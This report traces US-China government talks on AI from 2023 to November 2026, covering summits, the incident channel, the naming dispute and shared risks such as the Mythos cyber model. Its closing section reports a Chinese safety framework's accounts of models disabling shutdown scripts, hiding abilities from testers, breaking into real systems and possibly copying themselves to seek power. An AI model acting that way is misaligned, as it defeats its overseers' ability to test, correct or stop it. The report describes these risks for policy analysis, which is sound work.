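# Prospects for US-China transparency and cooperation on artificial intelligence

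## What would AI transparency and cooperation between the United States and China consist of?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human judgment, such as writing computer code, translating a contract or finding the weak points in a bank's network. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power and want their own companies to lead in it, but they also say it carries shared risks. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and agreed that year to government talks on AI.

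Chinese officials call the talks a dialogue on AI. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine far more able than any human, but in official American usage since September 2026 it simply means AI.

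Transparency here means giving a rival accurate information about one's AI capabilities, safety measures, incidents or intentions. Verification means checking, by technical or human means, whether the other side is keeping its commitments. A government can be transparent without allowing verification, by publishing a figure and asking the rival to trust it. It can also accept verification while revealing fairly little, if inspectors learn only whether it has stayed within a limit.

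### Five degrees of cooperation

Cooperation on AI could range from a conversation to an inspection regime. Most of what officials and scholars discuss falls into five levels, described here from least to most demanding.

1. Talking: officials meet and explain how they see the technology, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng did in New York on 20 September 2026.
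2. Notifying incidents: Washington might warn Beijing that a program now attacking Chinese servers is an American company's experiment gone wrong and not a military operation.
3. Exchanging safety practice: testers from the two countries might compare how they find out, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.
4. Adopting a common rule: Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, agreed in November 2024 that humans should always control nuclear weapons.
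5. Accepting verified limits: each country might cap the computing power that goes into training any one model and admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres.

The two governments have started with the less demanding items on this list. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". He added that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Chinese scholars had asked for much the same five months earlier. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed more expert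 dialogue, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing and confidence-building measures for military AI. The centre has some standing to say what Americans might accept, because it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. These are Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars and former officials meet without government authority.

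Neither Bessent's account of the agenda nor the Tsinghua scholars' proposals for the two governments includes verified limits, though loose common rules do appear. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

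Governments need not reach these degrees in order. The nuclear pledge of 2024 came almost two years before any agreement on an incident channel, and it required less of either side day to day. A general promise places little burden on a government until someone tries to check it, whereas an incident channel obliges a government to communicate when it would most like to keep quiet.

### Four things a government could reveal

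Everything beyond talking requires somebody to disclose something, and the price depends heavily on what.

Information about capabilities is usually the riskiest to share. It includes what a country's best models can do, what it is developing next and how much computing power it has for this work. If the leading country discloses details, it may show the other which methods work. If the trailing country admits to a large gap, it shows the leader that its technology restrictions are working and encourages more of them. Describing some capabilities is also dangerous. The American company Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few chosen parties in April 2026 because, by the company's account, the model is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers could use a full account of what such a model has found to choose their targets.

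Safety measures are less risky to share, at least in outline. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better way to test whether a model will obey its operators, Americans are safer too, and vice versa. The risk grows as more detail is shared. The results of a test for dangerous knowledge reveal information about a model's capabilities, and a precise description of a safeguard helps anyone who wants to get around it. Sharing "best practices", the phrase Bessent chose, is relatively low-risk because it can cover how a laboratory organises its tests without covering what the tests found.

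Reporting an AI incident can embarrass a government, because it admits that a company on its soil lost control of something. The report may also reveal an unpatched software flaw or a model unknown to outsiders. The case for reporting is still strong. In Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, argues that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A country that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate, which would harm both sides.

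A government can easily say that it intends to keep humans in charge of its weapons, so its rival has little reason to believe it. Statements of intention become valuable when they are specific enough to limit what the government can do, which also makes them harder to make. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, writes in his own contribution that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons is hard to achieve in the near term and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He therefore wants the two sides to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and find red lines that both could accept. That is a sensible programme, but it probably would not get far without some of the information that he expects both sides to withhold.

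Neither government holds all of this information. Private companies train the leading American models, and they do not always do what Washington wants. Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and that the company won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology. Any US promise to be transparent about frontier models therefore depends partly on what such companies will hand over.

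### Who decides in Washington

The president decides, and Trump's statements on regulating AI have been mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he also said "we have to watch it". When reporters asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he acknowledged a need for some regulation without saying what kind.

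The Treasury leads the talks. Bessent and He had met regularly for about a year and a half on tariffs, rare earths and the social media app TikTok, according to TTNews (2026), so a working channel already existed when the leaders wanted one for AI. Bessent also had his own reasons to care about AI. In April, he and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risks from Mythos. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joins him in the talks.

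Bessent is more supportive of disclosure than Trump. After the September meeting, he said that moving towards "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers" was very important, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that within days Trump said of America's lead that he was "not looking to open it up". The two positions are compatible if transparency means incidents and general safety practice, but not if it means capabilities.

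The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, controls the licences to buy advanced American AI chips, which China badly wants. Greer said that these export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, so the American negotiators were not offering chips in return for Chinese openness. The department tightened its rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had earlier said that the Treasury and Lutnick differed on chip restrictions, but he played down those differences in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

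The State Department would ordinarily run a security dialogue with a rival power, but it has a smaller part in the AI talks. Part of its visible work on China is with allies. Allison Hooker, a senior State Department official, was expected to lead the American side in the first formal US-EU talks on China in more than two years, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

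Congress does not take part in the dialogue but can limit what the negotiators may offer. A pending bill could require foreign companies, including the Dutch firm ASML, to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Members of Congress disagree widely on AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wants "some guardrails" but does not want the United States to lose its edge. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A dialogue or hotline needs no vote in Congress, but a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which is one reason to expect agreements that a later president can drop.

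### Who decides in Beijing

Xi makes the final decisions in Beijing and prefers to settle disputes with Trump in person. After the November chip rules, China maintained its trade truce and held back from retaliating. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, explained that Beijing recognised that different US agencies have "different practices". This suggests that Beijing takes the president's word as the American position and disregards what the departments do, as long as they do not harm China too much.

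Under Xi, He Lifeng's trade team handles the AI dialogue for China. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the first dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Preparations for the next session run through the same mechanism, with He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead figures, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

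China's foreign ministry has been sharper in public than Xi. When American technology executives called for slower AI development on safety grounds, the ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

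China's technology regulators know the most about how the state supervises its AI companies. The main ones are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the registration of public chatbots and similar services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* names only finance and trade officials at the eight-hour September session: Bessent, Greer, He and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Such a group can agree to set up a hotline, but comparing methods for testing a frontier model would require different participants.

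### How far ahead is the United States?

The size of the American lead matters because it affects what each side thinks it would give away by cooperating. Officials talk of a race but rarely say what winning would mean. Bessent, for example, has warned only that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. The two countries compete over models, the chips that run them and the data centres that house the chips, and a country can be close behind in one of these and far behind in another.

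In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead in AI at three to six months. In September Trump put it at a year or more. Neither explained how he measured the lead, and both were making a case. Bessent was arguing that the new model Mythos had changed the contest, and he called it a step change after which it would be "very difficult to catch up". Trump was explaining why he did not want to give ground. The lead may have grown over the summer, but in September The Business Times described Chinese companies as fast narrowing the gap, while American officials and AI companies accused them of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities.

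Other official figures concern hardware. Bessent said in April that the US share of the world's computing power was "in the 50s" per cent, up from the 30s, and he cited projections from unnamed studies of 70 or 80 per cent within a few years. Computing power helps a country build good models but does not show how good they are. In November he said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. He could be right about both this and the three to six months, since Chinese companies also train models on foreign chips that they buy or rent.

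Independent researchers have made more definite but more limited measurements of how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models. This lag is the time between a leading closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined the lag in May 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, did so in July. The British figure covers only cyber tasks, so it could differ a good deal from the lag in mathematics or biology.

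People often use the open-weight lag to estimate the gap in AI capability between the two countries, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models and the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The estimate is imprecise because it excludes Chinese models whose weights are private and includes open-weight models from America and Europe. It also counts a model only from the date outsiders can test it, so it leaves out anything that laboratories in either country have built but not yet shown to anyone.

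## What have the two governments agreed on AI since 2023?

American presidents met Xi six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Officials held formal talks on AI only twice in that period, in Geneva in 2024 and in New York in 2026. The two countries have signed no treaty on AI, and most of what they have agreed appears only in readouts, the governments' own published accounts of diplomatic meetings. Promises that both governments publish in the same words are fairly solid, since neither can easily disown them later, but several from 2026 are much weaker because they rest on one official's remarks to reporters.

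### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to resume high-level military communication and to work together against fentanyl trafficking, but on AI they promised only that their governments would talk. The White House said the talks should "address the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. China's foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results but did not describe its purpose. Neither government gave a date or an agenda for the talks.

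Two weeks earlier, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, both governments had joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. That declaration made it politically easy at home for both presidents to promise to discuss the harm.

The officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese delegation. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had explained their approach to AI safety and raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said that its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and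 that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement.

There was no second round, and the two sides' accounts of the first help explain why. The Americans wanted to talk about risk and had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese wanted to talk about those restrictions, and had little reason to return quickly to a forum that excluded their main grievance. Even so, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, China's foreign ministry still listed a second round among the things the two sides would arrange. Then Trump won the election in November, and the administration that had agreed to the talks had less than three months left.

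The Geneva talks may still have led to one result, the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima later that year. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, credits the talks with producing it. The timing fits, but Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had also been meeting regularly, so the idea could have reached the leaders through those meetings instead.

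### Two resolutions at the United Nations

While the bilateral talks stalled, the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. On 21 March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors.

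The American text, the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, focused on safety standards. It asked governments to encourage safeguards throughout the life of an AI system and not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese text focused on wider access to AI, including training, technology and a business environment free of discrimination, which many readers took as a criticism of US export controls.

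The two General Assembly resolutions are not binding, exclude military uses of AI, and create no body to check what members do. Co-sponsoring each other's resolutions therefore demanded little of either country and committed neither to do anything specifically for the other. It did establish some shared vocabulary, and it showed that American and Chinese diplomats could agree on several pages of text about AI when they left out the hardest subjects.

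### Busan and the pause under Trump

The new administration showed little interest in agreements on AI safety during its first year. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed. Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the countries could cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious diseases. The results the White House published concerned tariffs, fentanyl, farm goods and minerals, and no talks on AI followed.

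Scholars in Beijing kept asking for official talks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference. These were not statements of government policy, but they do suggest that Beijing was unlikely to refuse talks if Washington offered them.

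### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not say what the dialogue would cover.

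Bessent was more specific. He counted talks on "AI protocols", trade and investment as the visit's three most important achievements, and said the AI talks would aim to halt the "proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. That is an ambitious goal, because anyone can download an open-weight model. A serious effort to stop such models spreading would most affect the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones, which may explain why Guo kept his description general. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said more loosely that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

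Bessent also said that the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, that is, between mid-June and mid-July. Chinese officials never confirmed this, and no talks had taken place by late July. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning them for September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but had not settled the dates. About 18 weeks passed between the promise in Beijing and the meeting in New York, less than the six months between Woodside and Geneva.

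### New York, September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September during trade consultations. They talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried Xinhua's description of the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats generally use "candid" for a meeting that included disagreement.

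The incident channel seems to have been mainly an American idea. Bessent focused on it in New York, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That condition would have given the channel a rough threshold. A chatbot that leaked customer records would fall below it, and an AI agent that broke into a power company's network would probably be above it. When the two governments announced the channel a few days later, they referred simply to "incidents".

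### What Washington and Beijing published in September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before he and Trump met, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Washington, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is hard to reconcile with leaving things as they were.

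The two governments published separate lists of results. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September, and The Korea Times quoted its passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

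| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
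| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |
| Use of "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | No mention |

The passages match so closely that negotiators must have agreed on most of the sentences together. This makes September's result the year's firmest on AI, because neither government can later claim that the other invented the dialogue or the channel. But agreeing to "exchange views" only commits officials to attend and speak, and the two governments named no topics, working groups or lead ministries. They also left out Bessent's aim from May of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. They did include the word "benefits", which Chinese officials could use to raise their access to American technology, the subject on which the Geneva talks had stalled.

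The next exchange could take place in October under the American wording but had to be in November under the Chinese wording. Both governments called it the "next" exchange, so they were evidently starting a new count in 2026, with the New York session as the first and Geneva excluded.

Neither text indicates what would oblige a government to use the channel. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other. This omission matters more than the vague purpose of the dialogue. Officials can hold a useful conversation without agreeing on its subject in advance, but a duty officer deciding whether to call Beijing needs some idea of which incidents warrant a call. In May, Xiao Qian had urged the two governments to discuss terminology and frameworks for describing risk as well as communication about incidents, but they agreed to the communication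 before the other two.

The two armed forces also agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government publicly linked the memorandum to the AI channel, although an incident involving a military AI system could plausibly fall under both. CBS News reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in Washington but considered the steps towards cooperation important because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

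### The dispute over the name

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and he repeated the claim in November. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Xinhua used "AI" throughout the Chinese list. Chinese officials most likely declined to adopt the term but avoided embarrassing Trump over it.

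The disagreement has done no visible harm so far, but it could cause trouble in the incident channel if the governments never write a definition. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could cite the researchers' narrower meaning and argue that the accident was not an "SI incident". This would be a poor argument given official American usage, but a one-sentence definition would rule it out.

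The two sides also interpreted the agreement differently within days. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported. The Chinese comment focused on technological progress, as Guo's statement in May had, and gave no hint that Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to slow anyone's AI development.

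### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave his fullest description of the AI dialogue on 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and to prevent misunderstandings between them. He proposed that they exchange practices for evaluating models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, quoted these passages in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

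The speech went further than the September texts by proposing that the talks cover testing models before release. This is the most concrete subject that either government has publicly proposed for the talks, and technical staff could prepare papers on it. If American evaluators explained how they check whether a model can find software flaws, Chinese evaluators could run a similar check on their own models without either side sharing its results.

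Bessent said only that the Americans "expect" to exchange such practices, which is one party's statement about the future. Neither of the September texts includes model testing, and the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks nine days later refer to AI safety risks in general terms. Bessent also said that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was apparently still unfinished more than six weeks after the Washington summit. Before leaving for China, he said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

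His account of the purpose of the talks had also changed since the spring. In May he spoke of stopping powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which would require both governments to restrain companies. By November he was speaking of warnings and shared testing methods, which require much less. It is unclear from his public remarks whether he lowered his aims after hearing the Chinese position in New York or started with the easier items.

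### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that China and the United States should strengthen "communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua. In the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged to cooperate more on AI and drug control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. The action plan could include written commitments on AI, but neither government has said that it will.

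Trump announced the most discussed result at the White House on 20 November. He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in the two countries.

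The day before, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) had used a slightly different phrase, reporting an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It added that, by Trump's own account, he and Xi had discussed super intelligence with strong interest but had not gone into definitions. The financial news site gave no source for the phrase, so its report deserves less weight than Trump's recorded words, though it is consistent with them. Without discussing definitions, the two leaders could have agreed that guardrails are desirable, but not on what a company would have to do differently.

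Trump's announcement was less of a reversal than it first appeared. It surprised reporters because he had long argued that regulation would slow American companies and help China, but he and Kratsios have objected mainly to international bodies with power over American AI, and an understanding between two presidents creates no such body. It also leaves the competition in place. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" in the same press conference. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological lead. This is probably a fair description, so any guardrail that slowed the leading American companies would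 meet resistance in Washington.

Bessent added the unwritten pledge about military decisions in a television interview the same day, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders released a written declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the two leaders issued nothing comparable on AI.

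### What remained open in late November

No report of a separate November session of the AI dialogue has turned up. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the "next exchange" in the American text meant the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent's remark about advancing the dialogue there suggests the same. If so, the governments kept to their date by having the leaders and their teams discuss AI for part of an afternoon. That would fulfill a promise to exchange views but leave little time to compare how each country tests its models, the subject Bessent had raised nine days earlier.

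The White House had not published a readout of the Shenzhen summit when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterward, and it has apparently not published one since. There are American and Chinese texts to compare for September, but for November there are only a Chinese readout and remarks by Trump and Bessent, which partly overlap with it. Xi's statement that AI should remain under human control is broader than Bessent's pledge because it covers civilian systems, but it is less definite because it does not identify any decision that a human must take. There is no text of either the guardrails or the military pledge that one government could hold the other to.

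Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of 21 November, reporters expected them to settle unfinished business there on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. AI was not on that list. The United States, which hosts the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan noted, so a commitment by the whole group is unlikely. The two presidents could still put something about the guardrails in writing if they meet privately.

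### Where the results fall on the five degrees of cooperation

Most of the results since 2023 belong to the least demanding degree, talking. A few reach higher, but with less behind them.

| Result | Degree of cooperation | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023 | Talking | Led to one round of talks, in Geneva |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Adopting a common rule, in a weak form | General principles that bind nobody |
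| Lima, 2024 | Adopting a common rule | Both governments published the nuclear pledge |
| Busan, 2025 | Talking | A suggestion by Xi, with no talks that year |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talking | Talks began in September |
| Washington, September 2026: AI dialogue | Talking | One session in New York; no report of a separate November session |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Notifying incidents | Both governments published the plan; no definition of an incident |
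| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Exchanging safety practice | An American expectation |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: military decisions | Adopting a common rule | Bessent's spoken account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: "joint guardrails" | Adopting a common rule, if they acquire content | Trump's spoken account |

The two governments have not agreed to any verified limits on AI, and neither has publicly proposed any in their AI dialogue. The only specific AI rule they have jointly put in writing is still the nuclear pledge from Lima, which predates Trump's return to office. The incident channel is the nearest test of the 2026 agreements, because it is the only item that both governments have published and that either could finish without settling what "guardrails" means. An announcement of who will answer calls on the channel, and for what kind of incident, would be stronger evidence of progress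 than another summit statement about human control.

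## Do Washington and Beijing fear the same AI risks?

The two governments fear some of the same events but disagree about where the danger comes from. Officials of both countries worry about criminals using AI and about cyberattacks on essential systems, and each side tends to blame the other's models. Chinese leaders talk more than Trump does about humans losing control of AI. Fear of falling behind the rival has the most influence on policy in both capitals, and it limits what either government will do about the other dangers.

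### How Mythos brought AI to the Beijing summit

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker read data, take over a machine or shut it down. If the program's maker does not know about the mistake, users have no fix to install and are all exposed. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in strengthening their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

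In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. They add that Glasswing grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies therefore had reason to fear flaws that an American company could look for but they could not.

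Washington's immediate worry was American banks. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest to repair weaknesses and planned to do the same with regional and community banks. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets. Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI, and in April he estimated that China was only three to six months behind. Once a Chinese company published a comparable open-weight model, American safeguards would not be able to keep it from criminals, which probably gave the Treasury a reason to talk to Beijing.

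Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. Mythos probably does more to explain why Washington agreed to talks than why Beijing did, since the evidence that it mattered is much stronger on the American side. When Guo Jiakun announced the dialogue in May, he spoke only of AI's development and governance in general, and Chinese scholars had been asking for official talks since at least January, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

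### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese experts describe the same danger. In Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, and Sun Chenghao includes terrorists' use of AI among the risks that neither country can handle alone. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a guide to AI risks in September under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that an attacker can now launch a complex cyberattack by giving a model instructions in ordinary language.

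Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, shifted the conversation from what the two states might do to each other to a threat both could acknowledge. This focus makes it easier to start talks but leaves out much of what the two governments fear.

They also disagree about remedies, mainly because of open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safeguards on such models, and that developers cannot repair every copy already in circulation. But it also criticises closed models, the kind leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders, and they have at least one good example. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI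 models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems in July, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

Washington has acted on its fear of misuse by controlling access. In June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. It has no comparable restrictions on open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American open models for their "geostrategic value". They think Beijing would see pressure to restrict Chinese open models as an attempt to weaken China's industry. Both governments fear misuse, but neither has been willing to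 give up the advantages of open models to prevent it.

### Cyberattacks on banks and infrastructure

Chinese and American officials have voiced much the same fear about each other's AI models. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that he called for comprehensively strengthening AI security. Two months later, Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

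Neither man's remedy requires cooperation, and Bessent's would make Chen's problem worse. TC260 explains why in its September guide, warning that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. If one country's models find flaws much faster than the other's, the weaker country may be unable to repair its systems in time. From Beijing's point of view, the American lead is therefore itself a cyber risk, whatever Washington intends.

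In October 2025 a group of former officials, scholars and industry experts from both countries recommended a more cooperative remedy: that neither government attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. Their recommendation appears in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The lists of results from the September 2026 summit include an incident channel but no such promise. Governments can more easily agree to warn a rival about an accident than to give up a possible weapon.

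### Loss of human control

Chinese regulators have become more definite about the risk of losing control of AI with each edition of their safety framework. In September 2024 they wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later they added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In the 2026 edition they wrote that AI already shows a tendency to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape human control. They also described reported cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers or broke into real systems outside a test.

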